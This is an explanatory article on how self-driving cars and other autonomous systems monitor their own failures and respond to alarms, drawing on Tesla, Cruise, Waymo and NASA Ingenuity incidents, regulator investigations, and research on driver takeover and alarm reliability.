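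An alert just before a crash is of little use to a driver. At 30 metres per second, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared travels 45 metres before braking and another 64 before stopping. To avoid a stationary obstacle by braking, the driver needs the alert at least 3.6 seconds before the car would hit it, and earlier if the driver has to look up first.

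Tesla's answers to NHTSA revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the monitor detected nothing or alerted the driver too late. In each of these crashes, FSD also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it, so the driving software and its monitor failed together.

Both depended on the cameras, which makes such joint failures more likely. A monitor can easily detect a lens covered in mud, but fog is harder to detect because it hides distant objects first. Suppose fog halves an object's contrast with its background every 25 metres. Lane markings 10 metres ahead keep 76% of their contrast, while a car 100 metres ahead keeps only 6%. Much of the image still looks normal, but the network that should detect the car misses it. A monitor that uses only this image may also classify the road as empty, which a radar echo from 100 metres ahead would contradict.

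Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has argued that extra sensors make a car less safe because the software can't determine which is right when they disagree. This is a problem for steering, but a monitor could warn the driver of the disagreement without having to resolve it. This would cause more false alarms, since radar also picks up echoes from bridges and road signs.

The driver is a second, more independent monitor, though glare and fog also affect human eyes. Drivers can compensate only if they are watching and know that the car needs help. NHTSA says the circumstances of the nine crashes suggest that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD or that they had to take over.

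### Tesla's position and the open investigation

Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. It later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine incidents if the cars had already had it, which does not necessarily mean it would have prevented them. By the same estimate, the update would have made no difference in the other six. Tesla made this estimate after studying the crashes, so it does not show how well the update would handle new ones.

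In April 2025 Tesla said it had developed a way of reading the camera sensor, "direct photon counting", that removes the effect of glare. If it works as described, it would improve both the driving software and its monitor. It would help less with fog and dust, which scatter or block light before it reaches the camera. As of March 2026, NHTSA still had no information on when Tesla had released the update to the monitor or which cars had it.

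Tesla states on its website that FSD requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. NHTSA has asked the company whether some of its other statements, which give a different impression, are accurate. Tesla posted that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions", and Musk replied to a claim that it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that it can operate in all conditions.

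On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA26002. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* reports that it covers an estimated 3.2 million vehicles. An engineering analysis often comes before a recall, but it is not a finding that the cars are defective. FOX 13 Seattle's *NHTSA heightens investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system* reports that NHTSA was also examining six other crashes that might be related.

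NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter dated 2 July, asks Tesla for details missing from the public record, with answers due by 12 August. For each crash, NHTSA wants the number of visibility alerts and the time between the last alert and the impact. It asks Tesla to count separately any alerts that the driver could not see, which would show whether the car had detected a problem without warning the driver. It also asks which conditions the monitor cannot recognise, and how many examples of fog, glare and dust Tesla used to train and test two versions of the monitor.

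NHTSA asks how Tesla has reduced needless braking caused by false detections of poor visibility since April 2023, and whether the monitor then missed more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A driver watching the road could easily overlook a silent yellow message, and so might not take over even if the monitor detects the problem in time.

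### A car that misread its own collision

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, then General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath, at up to about 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

The car detected the collision, but its software wrongly classified it as a side impact, according to Cruise's recall report to NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023). The car therefore tried to pull over out of traffic when it should have stayed where it was. Pulling over makes sense after a minor scrape, because a stopped car in a traffic lane is a hazard, but here it caused a second injury.

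Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise's lawyers hired to find the technical causes, found that a side camera had the woman's feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the car's final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. The car made its final stop only after a check on its wheels detected one turning at a different speed from the others. This simple check could not identify pedestrians, but it used a different measurement from the software that had failed to track her.

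Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without checking. Engineers can turn that into a rule that the car must not move if a pedestrian was directly ahead just before a collision and the sensors can't find her afterwards. To apply this rule, the software has to remember what was there a moment earlier, but the car doesn't need a better detector.

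### When a traffic officer disappears from view

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, filed two recalls with NHTSA on 19 November 2026. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that each appears to cover the entire fleet of 4,488 driverless vehicles. One recall concerned officers who direct traffic by hand.

AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* gives the fullest account of that filing. On 8 May 2026, one of the officers directing traffic at an intersection signalled a Waymo car to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then hid the officer. The intersection looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. Reuters' report, in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, also says that the car followed the officer's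 directions until something temporarily hid the officer.

Neither account mentions any sign of doubt. The car had recognised the officer and obeyed, so a monitor that checked whether it could recognise hand signals would have found nothing wrong. The mistake came later, when the software could no longer detect the officer and acted as if the officer had withdrawn the order. The Cruise software made a similar mistake with a pedestrian it could no longer track. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes earlier cases in which Waymo cars stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

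A monitor could treat the officer's order as valid until the officer cancels it. That would have kept the car in place on 8 May, but it could also leave a car waiting after the officer has left. The engineers would need a second rule for that case, such as having the car ask a remote worker after a set time. Waymo finished updating its cars for this problem on 6 November, about six months after the crash.

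### Closed freeway lanes

The other November recall followed an attempt to fix the same kind of problem. In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs that closed a ramp and into freeway construction zones. On 18 May, seven more entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones. According to Waymo's filing on these events, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given more weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both.

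In the first case the car registers no uncertainty, while in the second it may recognise the closure and enter anyway. The filing reports that the Phoenix cars did not recognise the ramp signs, but it does not separate the two causes for the Bay Area cars. One passenger, Elliot Slade, said his car sped up among construction signs and flashing lights (CBS News, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*). This suggests the car was not treating the zone as a reason for caution, though Slade could not know what its software had detected.

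Waymo's repair addressed both causes. New software recognised construction zones better and gave them priority over other hazards. It also slowed the car when it detected that it might be in one. This cannot help if the software misses the zone entirely, so Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and to let remote staff do more if a car entered one. Information about a planned closure can reach a car even when its sensors miss the sign, but it does not cover a lane that police close without notice.

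All the cars had the new software by 29 June. But Rivers reports that Waymo's November filing lists eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a car tried to pass police who were deliberately slowing traffic on another freeway. Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer had to swerve in front of the car.

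California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, and Waymo then stopped driverless freeway trips everywhere. According to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, the department noted that the new incidents had happened after Waymo's corrective measures. Waymo said none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or an injury, and it was still working on a remedy.

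It is unclear from public accounts of the later incidents whether the cars' software detected a possible closure but still responded too weakly, or missed the closure because the June update had left gaps in what it could recognise. Waymo's engineers could not determine which part to repair from the number of incidents, which is the same in either case.

### A car that detected the danger and drove on

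Waymo's flood recall is the clearest case of a car that detected a problem. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and "proceeded at reduced speed", but the water was too deep. Engadget's *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* places the road in San Antonio, Texas.

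By the definitions used for monitors, this was a detection, so a test that scored only the detector would have counted it as a success. Slowing down is often a sensible response to uncertainty because it gives the car more time to collect information, but a car at the edge of deep water will still drive into it unless it stops.

On the day of the incident, Waymo used weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads where flooding was likely. This first repair narrowed the operating domain without changing the detector or the response, so safety depended less on what a car did when it met a flood. The restriction relies on weather information and maps, which can also be wrong, but they don't fail for the same reasons as the car's own sensors.

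### Ingenuity's last flight

Ingenuity, a small NASA helicopter designed for up to five test flights on Mars, made 72. Mars has no satellite positioning, so the helicopter measured its own movement by tracking pebbles and other ground features with a downward-facing camera. This method fails when the ground has no distinct features.

By January 2024 Ingenuity had reached an area of smooth, steep sand ripples. It made an emergency landing on its 71st flight. The 72nd, on 18 January, was a short vertical hop to help the team work out where the helicopter was. It climbed to about 12 metres, hovered, and began its descent 19 seconds after take-off. *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), published by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, reports flight data showing that after about 20 seconds the navigation system could not find enough features to track.

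NASA thinks the helicopter most likely then landed while moving sideways too fast. The impact on the slope made it pitch and roll suddenly, which overloaded the spinning rotor blades and snapped them. The evidence is incomplete because nobody could inspect the wreck. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, said that several scenarios fit the data and that the team believed too little surface texture was the most likely one.

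The helicopter therefore recorded a clear sign of trouble, since software that tracks features can count them, but responding to it was difficult. An aircraft in trouble normally lands, but Ingenuity needed an estimate of its sideways speed to land safely, and that estimate came from the same camera. Climbing away would not have solved the problem either, because the battery allowed only short flights and sand surrounded the helicopter. Tesla's drivers could take over if an alert reached them in time, but a control signal from Earth would have reached Ingenuity minutes after it landed.

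The designers had built the navigation system for flat ground with plenty of texture, and the sand under the last flights didn't fit those conditions. The team knew the risk after an emergency landing on similar ground, but the helicopter had landed on the sand, so any further flight had to take off from there.

### Why these cases cannot give a miss rate

A single well-documented case is enough to prove that a kind of failure can happen. The Cruise crash showed that a car can detect a collision and still choose a harmful response. Cases like these also identify the faulty step, such as a wrong label or a forgotten officer, which an average over thousands of runs would hide. But they cannot show how often a monitor fails, because investigators mostly see the failures that caused harm.

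Suppose that a timely alarm always prevents a crash and that one in ten missed dangers ends in one. Two very different monitors could then produce the same ten crashes:

| | 1% miss rate | 50% miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous situations | 10,000 | 200 |
| Alarm in time, no crash | 9,900 | 100 |
| No alarm, no crash | 90 | 90 |
| No alarm, crash | 10 | 10 |

An investigator who receives only the last row can't tell the two columns apart, because both show ten crashes in which the monitor gave no warning. The nine Tesla crashes have the same limitation. They show that the visibility monitor can fail in glare, but they could have happened even if it caught nearly every other case of glare.

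Waymo's recalls are unusual because they include harmless misses, such as the 11 closed-lane incidents in October and November. But Waymo has not published how many closures its cars handled correctly, so the failure rate is unknown. Eleven failures would be 1.1% of 1,000 closures but 0.011% of 100,000. The count may also be too low, since it includes only incidents where someone noticed that a car was in a closed lane.

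Companies control much of the evidence as well. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying all crashes in the same way, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. Cruise admitted in 2024 that it had filed a false report with NHTSA, which did not mention that its car had dragged the pedestrian.

Crash rates for a whole fleet avoid some of these problems because they account for miles driven as well as accidents. Potter reports that Waymo claims, based on its own comparisons, that its driverless cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) cites the newspaper's analysis of federal data, which found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. This is independent evidence of improvement, but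 it doesn't check the 95% figure because it doesn't compare Waymo with human drivers.

Even if Waymo's claims are right, they reflect the performance of the whole service, which depends partly on its choice of roads, its remote staff and the caution of other drivers. A fleet can have few crashes and still be bad at recognising closed lanes. None of the 11 closed-lane incidents involved a collision, so they would not have changed the crash rate.

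NHTSA has asked Tesla for figures that would help estimate a miss rate, including the miles driven with FSD each month and the number of correct alarms, false alarms and misses for both versions of the visibility monitor. Outsiders may never see the answers. When NHTSA upgraded the investigation, nearly all of the 55 documents in its public file were either fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, according to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*.

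## What happens after a monitor raises an alarm?

A Waymo car detected deep water and still drove into it. An alarm prevents harm only if the response to it works. Most responses need more than the alarm, such as a safe place to stop or an attentive person, and these can be hard to find in the conditions that set off the alarm.

### Stop, slow down or ask for help

An automated car has five main options after an alarm.

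| Response | What it needs | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Enough distance to brake | The stopped car blocks traffic or an ambulance |
| Pull over first | A free space and sensors good enough to reach it | Moving causes more harm, as when Cruise's car dragged a pedestrian |
| Continue with limits | A limit that removes the danger | The car drives slowly into the flood |
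| Hand control to a driver | A driver who can take over in time | The driver reacts late or steers badly |
| Ask a remote person | A working connection, a free agent and a clear view | The answer is late or wrong |

Stopping in the lane is the easiest response to build, but it leaves other road users to deal with a stopped car. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car that waits for help in an active lane, where a human driver would not stop, arguably belongs at Level 3 of driving automation, not Level 4.

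In remote assistance, a person elsewhere gives a self-driving car information or advice while its software keeps driving. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's agents answer questions from the cars but do not watch them continuously. If the software makes a mistake without detecting any uncertainty, the car sends no question and an agent can't help.

A slow connection matters less when remote staff advise a car than when they drive it, because a car that receives only advice can still brake for a pedestrian while it waits. Waymo's signals typically take 150 milliseconds to travel between a car and the company's American centres, and 250 milliseconds for centres abroad. Tesla's remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report on seven companies by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. At that speed a car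 moves 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds, a delay the report cites as potentially dangerous for remote driving.

The system also needs a plan for when nobody answers. Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, told Markey that a truck that gets no answer would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. This is a sensible default if the truck has somewhere to pull off.

### How long drivers take to regain control

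In a Level 3 car, the person in the driver's seat is the fallback. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies in *Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers about 81 metres in that time. Drivers responded faster in urgent situations and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

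The average takeover time is a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because the slowest drivers need far more time. In Eriksson and Stanton's *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), 26 people in a driving simulator took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over when there was no emergency. Some may have been in no hurry, so the longest times don't show how they would react to danger. But the short averages from urgent tests may also be misleading, because drivers in those tests have to respond within a few seconds or crash.

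Drivers may also steer poorly at first after taking back the wheel. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014), in *Transition to Manual*, found that drivers in a simulator needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. If a car hands over control just before a sharp bend, the driver may take the wheel in time and still leave the lane.

### What false alarms do to the people who answer them

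People learn how often an alarm is right and adjust how often they respond to it. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) tested this in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability*. Participants worked on another task while alarms sounded. Depending on the group, 25%, 50% or 75% of the alarms were real. For about nine in ten participants, the share of alarms they responded to was close to the share that were real.

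This could lead people to ignore most of the failures a good monitor detects. In the earlier example of rare failures, the monitor caught 90 of 100, but only 4% of its alarms were real. If the person in charge answered 4% of the alarms and could not tell which were real, they would act on about four of the 90 detected failures. The monitor alone would still miss 10% of failures, but the monitor and the person together would miss about 96%. Bliss and colleagues did not test alarms this unreliable, so the exact figure is a guess.

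In *The Benefits of Imperfect Diagnostic Automation*, Wickens and Dixon (2007) reviewed experiments with imperfect warning systems and estimated that people did worse with a system than without one when its reliability fell below about 70%. Reliability in such studies generally counts the times a system correctly gives no alarm as well as its correct alarms, so the monitor in the example, at 98%, would be well above this threshold.

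Engineers can reduce the burden on human operators by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. For example, a self-driving car might slow down after a weak signal and call a person only after a strong one. The person then sees fewer alarms, and a larger share of them are real. But this works only if the automatic response is safe when a weak signal reflects a real problem.

### The right question and the wrong answer

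At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of an undivided road. The bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

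The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, four of them before the Waymo car moved.

The car had stopped in time and requested a human check on the right question. It would have broken no law if it had waited until the bus folded its stop arms. The error came from the human check, which should have made the system safer.

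The NTSB has not explained why the agent answered "No" or what the agent could see, and the right fix depends on both. If the view was poor, Waymo would need to send better images or let agents answer "I can't tell". If the agent misread a clear picture, training or a second opinion might help. Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the agent outdated information. A delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain the error, because the bus had its signals on before the agent was asked and still had its stop arms out afterwards. The office also criticises Waymo's use of agents in the Philippines, but that cannot explain this error because the agent was in Michigan.

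All seven companies told Markey that their software would ignore dangerous advice, but his office says this case casts doubt on that. The software can reasonably reject advice that conflicts with something it has clearly detected, such as a cyclist in the suggested path. Rejecting the answer to a question it asked is much harder. To overrule the "No", the software would have needed strong evidence that the signals were active, and it would have had little reason to ask if it had that evidence.

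Waymo could reduce the risk from one agent's wrong "No" by requiring two agents to agree before a car passes a school bus. Waiting behind a bus whose signals are off delays the car by a minute or so, but passing one with active signals could kill a child. The second agent would add little protection, though, if both misread the same unclear image.

### Did the school-bus recall work?

Waymo had already recalled its software for a different school-bus problem. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025 after a car stopped for a bus and then drove around it, close to students who were getting off. The recall followed in December and covered 3,067 vehicles.

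In its recall report to NHTSA, Waymo traced the problem to features that keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A car that had correctly stopped for a school bus could classify itself as blocking the bus and set off again. The features had been there for some time, but the behaviour appeared only after an August 2025 update changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. To catch a fault like this, engineers need to test whether the car remains stopped as well as whether it stops in the first place.

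Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault and updated all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November 2025. By 1 December the Austin school district had counted 20 violations, and it said the latest citation came after the update, as reported in CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025). The district had asked Waymo to stop driving in the area while children got on and off buses, but the company refused.

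A pause of this kind is a fallback for the whole fleet that doesn't depend on any car recognising a bus or any agent answering correctly. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the safety researcher Philip Koopman asks what evidence should lead a company to pause. He suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used online bus-tracking data to keep the cars away from school buses.

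On 9 November 2026 NHTSA said it had opened an inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the recall had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished the update, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA also wants to find out what caused the later incidents. These may have a different cause from the earlier ones. The recall stopped cars from prioritizing getting out of a bus's way, but that would not prevent a car from acting on an agent's wrong answer.

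Waymo has gone eight months without a citation since March. This is encouraging, but the evidence is limited because those months include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A citation also requires someone to see the violation. Koopman notes that Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars, while reports from Atlanta depended on people noticing the violations. The lack of citations is therefore stronger evidence about Austin than about places without such cameras.

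### How many people does it take to answer?

A company needs enough agents to answer help requests from its whole fleet. If 1,000 cars each send one request an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, that makes 30,000 seconds of work an hour, enough to keep 8.3 people busy. If each car sends six requests an hour, the company needs 50 people.

The company needs more than the minimum number of agents because requests arrive unevenly. If they arrive randomly and independently, and the time per answer varies around 30 seconds, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait. With one request per car per hour, a car would wait about 34 seconds for a free agent if there were nine agents, and less than two seconds if there were twelve.

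Those 12 people would be overwhelmed if something made every car send a request after each ten minutes of driving. Together they can answer 24 requests a minute, but 1,000 moving cars would send 100. Waiting cars don't send new requests, so the queue would stop growing once only 240 cars were still driving and sending 24 requests a minute. The other 760 would be stopped, each waiting about 32 minutes per request.

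Doubling the staff from 12 agents to 24 would not solve this, because about 520 cars would still be stopped. The formula that made 12 agents look sufficient holds only if cars request help independently, and they don't when they all meet the same problem. Stopped cars can also block others, which then need help too, so the real queue may be longer.

Nobody outside the companies can do this calculation with real numbers, because all seven refused to tell Markey how often their cars receive help. Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026. At 30 seconds per answer, they could handle 2.8 requests per car per hour if every agent could answer every question, but agents can answer only the types of request for which Waymo has certified them. But Waymo told Markey in its letter that its cars resolve the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent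 answers.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Waymo's software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes asks an agent to confirm that the car may proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog.

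According to Waymo's (2026) filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, some signals had failed by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests began to rise well above the usual level and answers slowed down. Some cars waited at intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, but even a temporary stop can do harm. Waymo points out that some stops had ordinary causes, such as traffic jams, so the total overstates the effect of the backlog. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

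Emergency crews could not wait for the queue to clear. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, according to SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Two others got in the way of firefighters, including some on their way to the substation fire. City dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders and spent most of the two hours and 36 minutes on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo said that the surge in requests had slowed both the hotline and the answers that its stopped cars were waiting for.

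Suspending the service did not clear the streets immediately. SFMTA found that reports of problem cars peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension. Waymo had let passengers finish trips already in progress. A fleet needs time to leave the road, so its operator has to act while the queue is still short.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the problem during the blackout appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That fits Waymo's account, in which the cars could cross dark intersections but were waiting for confirmation. But the software also determined where they waited. A car that pulled over before asking would have caused less trouble when the answer was late, although finding a free space at a busy intersection is hard.

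Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark traffic lights. One request may only mean that one light has failed, but hundreds within a few minutes point to a shared cause, a blackout. Waymo can also mark a region as having no power. Its director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said that cars there "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

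More than 7,000 crossings are a reason to think the cars can cross at most dark signals without confirmation. But police officers directed traffic at some intersections during the blackout, and a car that treats such an intersection as an ordinary four-way stop could drive against an officer's orders. If the car doesn't request confirmation, a person also loses a chance to notice the officer. The change does little for other emergencies, such as an earthquake that damages roads and mobile networks, when the cars would need help with different problems and might have no connection to request it.

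Extra staff would help with a wider range of emergencies, but only if they could start work within minutes. The Voice of San Francisco reports that at the March hearing, Supervisor Bilal Mahmood called for a much larger workforce in emergencies and contrasted the roughly 50 minutes on hold with the 30 seconds the law requires. Waymo declined to say how many remote agents it has per car or when it would increase capacity.
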